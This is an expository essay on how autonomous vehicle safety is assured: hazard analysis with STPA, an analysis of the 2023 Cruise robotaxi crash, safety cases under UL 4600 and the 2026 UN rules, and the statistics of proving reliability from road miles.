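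The ten draft principles describe how a vehicle should drive. It should obey traffic law, maintain control at all times, detect and respond to hazards, interact safely with vulnerable road users and operate only within its design limits. According to a note by the law firm Lewis Silkin on Mondaq, the government decided there was no need for separate principles on cyber resilience, explainability or the ability to drive without human monitoring or control.

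The Department for Transport's reason is that other parts of the safety framework are better suited to many of the issues respondents raised. That framework also includes type approval, which tests a vehicle against technical standards, and supervision of vehicles in use. The department's *Call for Evidence Developing AV Regulatory Framework* covers cybersecurity separately, in its chapter on vehicles already on the road. As in the argument from competence, officials who judge driving would then not also have to judge encryption.

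Clinch and Chamberlayne, setting out the law firm Stewarts' response in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport And Centre For Connected And Autonomous*, object that the draft does not expressly address cyber resilience, data collection or monitoring, all of which they consider crucial to safe operation. *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, from the technology industry's trade body techUK, supports a narrow statement but asks the department to publish a map showing where the wider framework deals with each public concern, including cyber resilience. techUK fears that without this map, people may take a subject's absence from the statement to mean that nothing protects them.

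A hijacked vehicle that ran someone over would still breach the draft principle, because it would no longer be maintaining control and the principle makes no exception for intruders. The annual review could therefore count the collision. Authorisation is harder because it comes before there is any record of collisions. A vehicle might drive faultlessly in every test and still accept altered software from an unauthorised source. The official who authorises it would need to hear from whoever examined the update channel and know what to do if that examiner had doubts.

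The government has yet to settle those arrangements. In its September update, Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) expected the next consultation imminently and said the wider framework should address how companies manage cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life. techUK expects the consultation around the turn of the year. Parliament must also approve the final statement of principles before it takes effect, and may have to do so before anyone knows exactly what the separate cybersecurity rules will require.

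## One hazard analysis for accidents and attacks

When each profession assesses a machine separately, they rely on meetings to combine the results. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, would start by analysing the whole system instead. She argues that accidents come from inadequate control, when the people, software and organisations in charge of a system do not keep it within safe limits. A design mistake, a tired operator or an intruder can each cause this loss of control, so a single analysis of the system's controls could cover them all.

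### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Leveson named her theory STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) contrasts it with the fault-tree practice of assessing parts separately and combining the results. Leveson and Thomas accept that this practice suits machines whose parts behave the same alone as together, but it misses accidents caused by interactions between parts that are all working.

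One example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999. Sensors in its landing legs gave false touchdown signals as the legs unfolded. Engineers knew that such sensors did this, but the software requirements omitted it, so the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. In another example, a car-hire company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Ferries move cars with their engines off, so the hire cars could not drive off when they reached port, and the ferry service stopped until tow trucks had cleared the decks. No part had failed, and the people who chose the device had no obvious reason to consult a ferry operator.

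STAMP describes a system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller sends commands to something below it and receives feedback. The controller may be software, a driver, a manager or a regulator. It acts on a *process model*, its current picture of what it controls. If that picture is wrong, a normally sensible command can do harm. The remote operator who took "vehicle holding" to mean that the delivery vehicle had stopped had a false process model. An attacker who alters the pedestrian detector's threshold creates one in the driving software.

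### STPA step by step

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the hazard analysis that Leveson built on this theory. Analysts begin by asking stakeholders which losses they cannot accept. Leveson and Thomas include injury, damage, a failed mission and the leak of sensitive information. The analysts then list the system hazards that could lead to those losses under worst-case conditions in its surroundings. Each hazard must describe the whole system without naming a cause, so analysts would list "the vehicle does not keep a safe distance from people" instead of "brake failure". Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than seven to ten hazards. Analysts reverse each hazard to get a constraint, such as "the vehicle must keep a safe distance from people".

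The second step is to draw the control structure. For the delivery vehicle, the brakes would be at the bottom, with the driving software above them, then the remote operator, the company and the regulator. Downward arrows show commands and upward arrows show feedback. The drawing alone can reveal a fault, such as a screen that does not show the vehicle's speed to the operator who has to decide when to stop it.

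In the third step, analysts take each command in turn and ask when it would be unsafe. STPA recognises four forms of unsafe control action:

1. The controller does not give a command that safety requires.
2. The controller gives a command that creates a hazard.
3. The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. The command stops too soon or continues too long.

Each entry has to state the circumstances, because braking that is safe at a crossing may be unsafe on a motorway with a lorry close behind.

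The last step is to write loss scenarios. Some explain why a controller might give an unsafe command, perhaps because of missing feedback or a badly written rule. Others explain why a safe command might have no effect, for example when the software commands full braking but the pads have worn away. Engineers turn the scenarios into requirements and tests, and can use them as evidence in a safety case.

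### Why the security version starts from losses

William Young, a US Air Force officer, and Leveson extended the method to security in papers published in 2013 and 2014. Their version, STPA-Sec, keeps the same steps, but analysts also consider how someone could cause each scenario on purpose. For instance, the operator's stop command might not arrive because the signal is weak or because somebody is jamming the link. A stop command might also arrive from an intruder using a stolen password, when nobody in the control room sent one.

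Zhao lists STPA-Sec among the joint methods for safety and security, and describes security analysis as starting from assets, attackers and vulnerabilities. Young and Leveson objected that starting from threats leads to tactical questions about how to block a particular attack before the organisation has decided what it most needs to protect. Defenders can also control which states their system can enter, but not who attacks them or how.

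A constraint written this way stays valid longer than a list of attacks. When somebody published the method for disabling the delivery vehicle's brakes, the attack's risk value under ISO/SAE 21434 rose from 2 to 5. The loss, hazard and constraint in an STPA-Sec analysis would have stayed the same. The security team would still need to follow what attackers can do, however, because the STPA-Sec analysis would not show that a patch had become urgent.

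### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), crossed a junction in San Francisco beside a Nissan with a human driver. The Nissan hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the taxi's lane. The taxi struck her at about 30 kilometres an hour and stopped with her underneath. It then began to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres.

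Cruise commissioned one investigation from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and another from the engineering consultancy Exponent, and released both in a filing with a Californian regulator (Cruise, 2024). Koopman (2024) combined their timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* and drew safety lessons that both firms had left out of scope. Exponent organised its findings as a root cause with contributing factors, but the findings also fit the steps of STPA.

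The central unsafe control action was the command to pull over while a person was under the vehicle. The other three forms of unsafe control action also appear in the timeline.

| Form | Example from the crash |
|---|---|
| Command not given | The software did not order an emergency stop after the impact |
| Unsafe command given | The software ordered the car to pull over with the woman beneath it |
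| Wrong time or order | Braking commands began 0.25 seconds before impact, and the car later moved off before remote staff had assessed the scene |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The car held its first stop for about a twentieth of a second |

The command followed from a false process model. Cruise's software located the collision using tracking data from the moment before impact. By then the car's body hid most of the woman from the laser sensors, which could detect only a raised leg on the side nearest the next lane, so the software recorded a side impact. Its rule for this kind of side impact was to pull over to the outermost lane, whereas a frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but because of a map error the software did not recognize its position as a stopping place.

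Contrary evidence was available from a side camera, which showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, and from one front wheel, which spun as her body resisted the car's motion. The car finally stopped because the software detected a mismatch in wheel rotation, but it never identified a person as the cause. Exponent reported no hardware or software fault that contributed to the crash. It also found that the software's intermittent failure to classify her as a pedestrian did not affect the pull-over, because after a collision the software treated every unidentified object as a possible person. Better pedestrian recognition would therefore not have corrected the decision to pull over unless the software had also located her correctly.

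The first impact is more open to dispute. Exponent calculated that the taxi had to start braking 0.78 seconds before contact to avoid hitting her, which was roughly when she landed in the lane, and concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable. Koopman points to earlier warnings. Almost five seconds before the taxi hit her, its software predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with the two colliding, but it checked only whether either path would cross the taxi's. The taxi also accelerated while she was crossing its lane.

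Koopman recommends that a vehicle not move after a collision until the position of every vulnerable person, including anyone who may be underneath it, is unambiguous. This rule has the form of an STPA constraint. An analyst could have reached it by asking when a command to pull over could be unsafe, without imagining the Nissan or the rest of a sequence of events that Cruise staff had called unrealistic. That is easier to see with hindsight, and nobody knows whether an STPA team at Cruise would have written the constraint before the crash. Leveson and Thomas recommend a related method, CAST, for investigating past accidents.

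The rule that a car must wait for confirmation would also help against an attacker. Nobody has suggested that an attack played a part in San Francisco, but someone who altered lane markings in the car's map could mislead the car in the same way. However, the rule could also let attackers immobilise cars across a city by forging a collision signal, so an analyst would have to apply the four steps to the rule itself.

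Feedback also failed higher up. Remote assistance contractors in Arizona connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving. A bystander called the emergency services, and there is no indication that the remote staff or anyone else at Cruise did. Cruise's incident team first rated the crash as minor and, according to one employee, abandoned its response plan as "too manually intensive". A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood that evening, but news of the dragging did not spread through the company until an engineer posted a message at 3.45 the next morning.

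More than 100 employees had that information before Cruise met regulators later in the day. The staff at those meetings relied on a video to show what had happened and did not point out the dragging. Poor internet connections disrupted the video in three of the meetings. The California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October and said that the omission had hindered its evaluation of the cars' safety. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and coordination, and found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. Whatever the intent, the department had overseen the fleet for about ten days with incomplete information about its worst crash, until Cruise shared the full video in mid-October.

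These failures made the aftermath worse but did not cause the dragging. The controls that might have prevented it were earlier decisions about the cars' design and when they were ready to run without a human supervisor on board. Koopman thinks Cruise removed the supervisors too soon, and suggests that public anger over stranded robotaxis blocking streets may have encouraged a design that cleared the lane quickly. Neither investigation could test this, because both excluded Cruise's wider safety processes. Smith (2024) observed that the Quinn Emanuel report does not cover GM's internal discussions. An analyst who drew the control structure from these documents would have to leave much of the upper part blank.

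### How STPA compares with older methods

Leveson and Thomas report, without giving figures, that in every comparison so far STPA found all the causal scenarios that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. A presentation published by INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, gives a reason to expect different results. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers list the ways each part can fail and trace the consequences, includes failures that endanger nobody, while STPA includes dangerous behaviour in which nothing fails. Both methods cover failures that are dangerous.

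Published trials give a more mixed picture:

- The Electric Power Research Institute, an American industry body, had specialists apply several methods to a nuclear plant design. By Leveson's account, only the STPA analysts found a scenario that had already happened at a real plant and that nobody had told them about. This is a good test because the answer existed in advance, but it concerned a single incident.
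- Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner ran a controlled experiment in 2015 with 21 students, who applied fault trees, FMEA and STPA to train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. STPA produced a wider range of software safety requirements. It also took these inexperienced analysts longer, which conflicts with the claim of lower cost. The three methods did not differ significantly in ease of use.
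- Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues compared FMEA with STPA in 2019 on a car's forward collision-avoidance system. They concluded that the two gave similar results.

STPA probably helps analysts find software problems that failure-based methods overlook, but the trials do not show that it always finds everything the others find. Counts of hazards are also hard to interpret, because a method that examines every command in four ways will tend to produce a long list, and two entries may describe the same problem. None of these trials measured whether the resulting machines had fewer accidents, and none tested the analysts against attackers.

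### Objections and replies

STPA produces constraints but no probabilities, so an engineer cannot use it to show that dangerous hardware failures occur less than once in 100 million hours. Leveson and Thomas reply that probabilities make sense only for random events, and that software and people do not fail at random. They cite the Boeing 787, whose battery maker expected a cell to vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013, when the whole fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. That estimate was badly wrong, but estimates can still be useful for brake pads, which wear at rates engineers can measure.

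The two kinds of analysis can be used together. *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy* (Barker, Groom and Hussain, 2025) keeps numerical integrity targets for autonomous ships and presents its approach as a complement to STPA. It notes that Britain's defence safety standard already highlights STPA for complex systems. *STPA Guide*, which Berger wrote for the Finnish research centre VTT, covers optional extensions and the Risk Priority Number. FMEA users calculate this score to help decide which problems to fix first, but it is not a probability of harm.

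Results also depend on the analyst, especially in the last step, where the analyst has to think up scenarios. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for this step, partly because new practitioners get stuck and reviewers need a way to find gaps. The structure is a fair response to the objection that results vary by analyst, though the need for it confirms that the problem is real. Fault trees have the same weakness, since somebody has to think of each branch.

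No one can show that an STPA analysis is complete. If the delivery vehicle's control structure contains 12 commands, STPA's four forms of unsafe control action give 48 cases. A reviewer can check that the team considered all 48, but cannot tell from them whether the team forgot a thirteenth command, such as retraining the detector. Leveson and Thomas write that STPA ensures the inclusion of all potential causes of a loss. That claim is too strong, because the analysis can miss causes that the diagram omits or the team does not think of.

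The diagram also has a security gap, because it shows which controllers exchange information but not the cables and networks that carry it. An attacker might get from the parcel-tracking system to the brakes through a network that both share, and no arrow would show that route. Leveson and Thomas advise teams to add such details when they write scenarios. In 2017, Ivo Friedberg and colleagues introduced STPA-SafeSec, which adds a second diagram of the physical components and their connections.

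Confidentiality fits this kind of analysis least well. A thief can copy customers' addresses without changing a command or falsifying any feedback, so every control loop keeps working normally. Leveson and Thomas include leaked information in their list of losses, and a team could treat permission to read a file as a command that someone might wrongly give. This works for a badly set permission, but it helps less with a thief who infers where customers live from the vehicle's encrypted radio traffic, because no controller gave that permission. The makers would still need a conventional security review of what the vehicle reveals and who could be listening.

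## One argument that holds all the evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its supporters think the professions mainly need a shared argument, in which each can see what its findings are for and what they depend on. Engineers may take the evidence from fault trees, STPA, attack tests or experiments with operators, provided they explain why it supports the conclusion. For example, a hazard analysis of braking commands and a security review of radio traffic can inform the same decision without using the same method.

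Britain's nuclear and offshore industries were early users of safety cases. In 1988 an explosion and fire on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, killed 167 people. A public inquiry under Lord Cullen recommended that each operator submit a safety case for its installation, because the operator knew the platform best and should have to explain to the regulator why it was safe. HORIBA MIRA gave the Department for Transport similar advice about low-speed automated vehicles in its *MIRA AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023). It rejected a prescriptive approval scheme because the technology was changing quickly and nobody had a standard method for assuring its safety.

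### The parts of a safety case

In the 1990s, engineers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a way to draw these arguments. GSN has its own names and shapes for the parts of a case.

| Part | What it does | GSN name and shape | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | States something that may be true or false | Goal, a rectangle | The vehicle can stop before it reaches a pedestrian |
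| Argument | Explains how lower claims or evidence support a higher claim | Strategy, a parallelogram | Consider everything that affects the stopping distance |
| Evidence | Gives a reason to believe a claim | Solution, a circle | A report of brake tests on a track |
| Context | Fixes the conditions and the meaning of terms | Context, a rounded rectangle | Town streets, daylight, no snow, at most 36 kilometres an hour |
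| Assumption | States something the case relies on without proving it | Assumption, an oval marked "A" | The road surface gives normal grip |

A line with a solid arrowhead runs from a claim to whatever supports it, and one with a hollow arrowhead runs to its context or assumptions. A small diamond under a claim means that nobody has supported it yet. These diamonds show an assessor where work is missing, which is easy to overlook in 300 pages of prose.

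### A small case for the delivery vehicle

The makers of the delivery vehicle might start from the claim that it is acceptably safe at pedestrian crossings within its operational design domain. Their strategy is to divide this claim among the four professions. The figures are again invented.

| Branch | Claim | Main evidence | What it assumes from another branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | On a full braking command, the vehicle slows by at least 5 metres per second every second | Brake tests, a fault tree, pad inspections | Security: nobody can block or forge the command |
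| Machine learning | The detector reports pedestrians at 25 metres or more | Scores on held-out images, track tests | Security: the vehicle runs the software that the team tested. Reliability: the cameras stay clean and aligned |
| Security | No outsider can alter the software or command the vehicle | A threat model, attack tests | Human factors: staff follow the procedure for approving updates |
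| Human factors | When the vehicle refers a scene to the operator, he understands it and orders any necessary stop within two seconds | Experiments with participants | Machine learning: false alarms are rare. Security: the screen shows genuine data |

Every branch depends on at least one other. The human-factors team can test whether operators understand a message, but it can only assume that the detector will rarely raise a false alarm. In GSN, the team can replace this assumption with an "away goal", a claim that one part of the case uses and another part supports. The machine-learning team then has to provide evidence about false alarms, and an assessor can check whether it has.

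Writing the claims side by side also shows that an operator who performs exactly as claimed would still be too late. At 10 metres per second, the vehicle covers 20 metres during the operator's two seconds and another 15 metres while it reacts and brakes. That makes 35 metres, but the detector reports pedestrians at 25 metres. The makers could have the vehicle brake while it waits for the operator's answer, or limit it to 27 kilometres an hour near crossings, which would reduce the total to about 24 metres.

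An assessor would also have to check for circular reasoning. Here the security claim depends on people, and the claim about the operator's performance depends on security. The argument is not circular, because the two claims concern different people and different equipment. But if the approval procedure relied on the same screen that an intruder could falsify, each claim would depend on the other.

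Dividing the case by profession makes it easy to assign work, but does not show that the four claims cover every way the vehicle could hit someone. The makers would still need a hazard analysis for that, and Leveson and Thomas's method, STPA, could provide one. STPA and the safety case can therefore work together, although Leveson is a prominent critic of safety cases.

### What UL 4600 asks for

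In 2020 the American standards organisation UL published UL 4600, its standard for evaluating the safety of autonomous products. Koopman was the main author of the original draft, and a third edition followed in 2023. The standard applies to machines that operate without human supervision, and its central requirement is a safety case.

ISO 26262 also requires a safety case, but it gives much more direction about methods. For software at ASIL D, for example, it highly recommends tests that show each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. UL 4600 leaves the choice of method to the developer and sets no maximum crash rate or minimum test mileage. Much of the document consists of prompts that list hazards, common mistakes and kinds of evidence to consider. Some prompts are mandatory, but a developer can set others aside by recording a good reason.

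The prompts cover all four professions' concerns to some extent, including sensor faults, gaps in training data, maintenance errors and people who behave unexpectedly around the vehicle. The standard also requires a security plan, but leaves the details to specialist security standards. A prompt about unusual pedestrians might have led the makers to think of the woman with the cardboard, though no list can include every object someone might carry.

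This freedom makes the assessor's job harder. A company can count how many of its tests meet a coverage rule, but under UL 4600, two companies could present very different arguments for similar vehicles, and an independent assessor would have to judge whether each argument is good enough.

### Building the case with SACE

UL 4600 describes what a finished safety case should address. In 2022, Richard Hawkins and colleagues at York published a method for producing one, called SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments). At each of its eight stages, engineers keep the results as evidence and fill in a GSN template to explain what those results support.

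The first stage defines the operating context, which for the delivery vehicle includes the streets, weather, traffic and tasks it will meet. The second identifies hazardous scenarios, such as the vehicle not slowing down when someone steps off the kerb. The third defines a safe operating concept, which states how the vehicle must behave to keep the risk acceptable. For example, one rule might be that it must stop before reaching anyone on a crossing.

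In the fourth and fifth stages, the engineers turn that rule into safety requirements and show that the design meets them. The requirements are a detection range of 25 metres, a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and a minimum braking rate. In the sixth stage, the engineers address failures that the design could introduce, such as a camera freezing on an old image.

In the seventh stage, the engineers consider what happens outside the intended context. The vehicle is not designed to deliver parcels in snow, but if snow starts to fall while it is on the road, it has to recognise the change and reach a safe place. In the final stage, the engineers use tests, simulation or analysis to verify that the vehicle meets its safety requirements.

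SACE covers the whole machine, and York's companion method AMLAS covers its learned components. None of SACE's eight stages is devoted to security. A company could combine SACE with Johnson's framework, also from York, but would then have to decide which SACE results the security team should review, and when.

### The United Nations rules of June 2026

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's forum for vehicle regulation, WP.29, adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. WP.29 put nearly the same approach into two documents because its members follow two treaties. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. UN Regulation No. 185, which belongs to a 1958 agreement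 under which an authority approves each vehicle type, covers goods vehicles and so would apply to the delivery vehicle.

A Japanese official who helped lead the drafting told WP.29 in March that the rules rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on a manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, reports his remarks in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The rules require a vehicle to be at least as safe as one driven by a competent and careful human. According to GlobalAutoRegs, draft guidance would let manufacturers show this by comparing the vehicle with human drivers, assessing its behaviour, or combining approaches, with none presumed better.

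Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's account of the January draft, describes the main duties:

- **Safety management system.** The manufacturer must manage safety from development until after the vehicle is in use, with periodic internal and external audits.
- **Safety case.** Its claims, arguments and evidence must show that the system is free from unreasonable risk within a described operational design domain.
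- **Simulation, track and road tests.** Authorities assess whether the tests and simulations are believable, and can ask for more. A simulated woman with cardboard would count for little unless the detector reacted to her much as it would to a real one.
- **User interaction.** When somebody tries to activate a driving feature, the system must immediately indicate whether the attempt succeeded.
- **In-service monitoring and reporting.** The manufacturer must investigate safety-related events, report them to the authorities and use them to improve its hazard analysis.

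Sidley adds that the rules require a protected data recorder but set no numerical performance limits. In *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*, Gardner (2026) describes the adopted version similarly and stresses that no single kind of test is enough. Two weeks before the vote, delegates had a proposal to make manufacturers document the coverage and limits of each set of simulation tools (listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, 2026). An assessor needs that information to know which claims a simulation can support.

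Cybersecurity has a smaller place in the draft and is not among the six parts that the American road-safety agency, NHTSA, lists in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). The draft did contain some cybersecurity and software requirements, which a UN task force reviewed in April, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). AUTOCRYPT, which sells vehicle security products, describes the rules in *The UN GTR for ADS* as consistent with UN Regulation 155 on cybersecurity and Regulation 156 on software updates. Much of the detailed security assessment therefore stays in separate files. A Regulation 155 certificate would show that the delivery vehicle's maker has a system for managing attacks, but the safety case would still need evidence that an intruder cannot change the detector's threshold.

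The rules do not require or forbid any particular technology, including AI. WP.29 had adopted separate, general recommendations on AI two years earlier. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), updates from AI functions should not significantly change a certified function unless it is certified again. Retraining the detector to recognise people with large objects could easily be such a change. GlobalAutoRegs also lists a proposal for a separate AI management system that would cover data and model development alongside the existing systems for safety, cybersecurity and updates.

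### When the rules take effect

WP.29's vote established the global technical regulation, but each country still has to decide whether to put it into national law. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own regulations.

Regulation No. 185 follows a different procedure. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that it was expected to enter into force in about a month, but the United Nations (2026) still called it a draft in its formal notice of 30 July. It becomes law in participating countries unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object within six months, so it will probably take effect around 30 January 2027. The Department for Transport also expects this to happen in early 2027.

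Manufacturers may have to begin before the guidance on how to apply the rules is settled. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), the guidance is expected to be adopted in March 2027 at the earliest, and the working group foresees at least two rounds of amendments.

The SELF DRIVE Act, a US bill, would make safety cases a federal requirement. FenderBender's *House Hearing Debates Autonomous Vehicles and Data Access Issues* (2026) describes a discussion draft that called for details of hardware, software, sensors, the operational design domain and behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists. The bill passed a House subcommittee by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026. It was still before the full Energy and Commerce Committee that spring, when the National Law Review expected further changes. In July, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car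 Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the administration was developing its own requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road.

Critics of the bill say the safety cases would receive too little scrutiny. Consumer Reports warned that manufacturers could certify their own claims without independent verification. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents truckers, complained that companies might never have to show their cases to the government, according to Land Line's *Don’t take the driverless trucking company’s word for it, OOIDA says* (2026). The truckers have a commercial interest in delaying driverless trucks, but their point is sound, because a safety case that nobody outside the company reads benefits the public only through what the company learns by writing it.

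### Arguments written to persuade

A safety case can also mislead the people who write it. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that the case had missed the key dangers. The people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with more than 30 years of service must be safe. They left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and 30 per cent unclassified, and the independent adviser signed off the work without checking it properly.

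Leveson made a wider version of this criticism in a 2011 article on safety cases in regulation. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, which psychologists call confirmation bias. She argued that engineers should try to show how the system could be unsafe, as they do in a hazard analysis.

Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but calling them "risk cases", making them shorter and easier to understand, and having the people who operate the equipment do more of the work. Other reformers would make the search for contrary evidence part of the argument. In Assurance 2.0, a method by Bloomfield and Rushby, authors have to record "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim or a step in the reasoning might be wrong. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) applies the method to driverless cars.

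For the delivery vehicle, one defeater would be that the detector's test images contain almost no people carrying large objects. The makers could answer it with new tests, restrict the vehicle's use or admit that the claim does not hold. Writing defeaters down makes it harder to ignore a known weakness, but a team under pressure may write only those it can easily answer. Paying outsiders to write some of them would help.

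### Who can judge the whole argument

A safety case brings back the problem of competence that led Johnson and Kelly to favour separate assessments, because someone has to decide whether the top claim follows from all the evidence beneath it. An assessor who understands only brakes may examine the branch about brakes closely and accept the rest because the diagram looks complete.

Supporters can reply that nobody has to judge everything, because specialists can assess their own branches while a lead assessor checks the away goals that connect them. At the crossing, the lead assessor could notice that 35 metres is more than 25 without knowing how to train a detector. The method works less well when one branch depends on technical details in another. For example, to judge whether false alarms will distract an operator, someone has to understand both how the errors cluster and how people respond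 to repeated alarms.

Experienced companies can also reach different conclusions about the same vehicle. Aurora, a driverless-lorry company, completed its safety case before it began carrying freight in Texas with no one on board in spring 2025. Within weeks it put a person back in the driver's seat at the request of the lorry's manufacturer, PACCAR, which cited prototype parts. Aurora maintained that its safety case showed the person was unnecessary. Two companies can use a written argument to find the claim they disagree about, but they still need a rule for who decides.

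### Evidence that safety cases work

There is little experimental evidence that safety cases make systems safer. Leveson complained that most of the literature offered opinions or advice on writing cases and hardly any data on their effects. In 2017 David Rinehart, John Knight and Jonathan Rowanhill published a year-long study for NASA that drew on more than 50 sources and interviews with nearly a dozen practitioners. They identified seven claimed benefits and collected evidence for and against each, but much of it came from experience rather than controlled comparisons.

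The offshore record is hard to interpret too. Britain has had no accident on the scale of Piper Alpha since the safety-case rules took effect, but regulators, equipment and working practices changed at the same time, so nobody can isolate the effect of the safety cases.

Supporters of safety cases can fairly point out that the alternatives have similar gaps. Many methods in ISO 26262 rest on engineering experience and agreement among experts, and the trials of STPA did not measure accidents either. This gives less reason to prefer the alternatives, but it adds no support for safety cases. Researchers could run a modest experiment in which they plant known flaws in the evidence for a machine, give it to some reviewers as a safety case and to others as four separate reports, and count the flaws each group finds. Flaws that involve two branches would be the most informative, since those are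 the ones a shared argument should expose.

### Keeping the argument up to date

Software changes can make a safety case wrong soon after an assessor accepts it. The encryption patch that slowed the delivery vehicle's reactions by 0.3 seconds is manageable because an engineer can trace the reaction time to every claim that depends on it. The vehicle can still stop in time on its own, but not when it refers a scene to the operator. At 27 kilometres an hour it would then need nearly 27 metres to stop, so the lower speed limit near crossings would no longer be enough.

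Some changes come from use rather than from a patch. In 2015 Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed "dynamic safety cases", which use operating data to continually update engineers' confidence in each claim and prompt them to revise the argument. UL 4600 includes a simpler version, in which developers attach safety performance indicators to claims. A measurement outside its limit shows that part of the case may be false.

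Suppose the case assumes that the operator hears 20 false alarms a day, but the fleet's logs record 60 after the makers retrain the detector. The indicator should alert the human-factors team as well as the machine-learning team, because the human-factors experiments assumed fewer interruptions. It should do so even if no one has been hurt and the detector's average score has improved.

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2025) proposes a requirements-based life cycle for an automated vehicle's safety argument. Linking the argument to those requirements could make updates faster, though software can only follow the links that engineers have recorded. People still have to decide whether old evidence applies to a new version, and a company that releases updates every week may not have enough people to do this.

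Fleet data also give poor warning of attacks. When somebody publishes a way to disable the brakes, the security branch of the argument may suddenly stop being valid, even though every vehicle is still behaving normally. The makers would have to watch for newly disclosed vulnerabilities as well as unusual driving, and give someone the authority to stop the fleet while they repair the argument. The truckers' association made a related complaint that the SELF DRIVE Act would not require companies to take vehicles off the road after a cyber incident.

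## The record in operation as the main evidence

The fourth view gives most weight to what happens once the machine is in use, since a safety case can fall out of date and a hazard analysis can miss the cause that matters. If the delivery vehicle hits someone at a crossing, the collision is counted whatever its cause, and nobody has to convert a risk value into an integrity level first. On this view, a fleet that has driven far enough with few enough injuries would settle questions that the separate fields cannot settle by argument.

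How far is far enough depends on how rare the harm is, and for the worst kinds of harm the distances are very long.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the vehicle passes a crossing *n* times, and each pass carries the same small probability *p* of a collision, whatever happened on the others. The chance of no collisions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit on *p* is the value at which this chance is only 5 per cent, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*. After 30,000 crossings without a collision, the makers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the vehicle hits someone no more than once in 10,000 crossings.

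The same rule applies to operating hours. Demonstrating Koopman and Wagner's target of one critical failure per billion hours would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years for a fleet of 1,000 vehicles running day and night. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that nobody can demonstrate such rates by testing. They also ruled out having separate teams write several versions of the software and multiplying the versions' failure probabilities, because no feasible experiment could confirm that the versions fail independently at such low rates.

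Road deaths are common enough to put the required test mileage within reach. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated it in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans were dying on the roads at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of continuous driving at 25 miles an hour, and would show only that the cars are no worse than average. A single death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles, because that precision requires nearly 100 deaths.

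### From past miles to future ones

A record of driving without failures can be used to calculate the chance that the next stretch will also be free of failures, which an upper limit on the failure rate does not give. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, derives this chance for an assessor who knows nothing about a machine's failure rate *λ* and treats every value as equally plausible. After *T* hours without a failure, each value has a weight proportional to e^(−*λT*), so high rates become less plausible. At any given rate, the chance of running *t* more hours without a failure is e^(−*λt*). The weighted average of that chance is *T*/(*T* + *t*).

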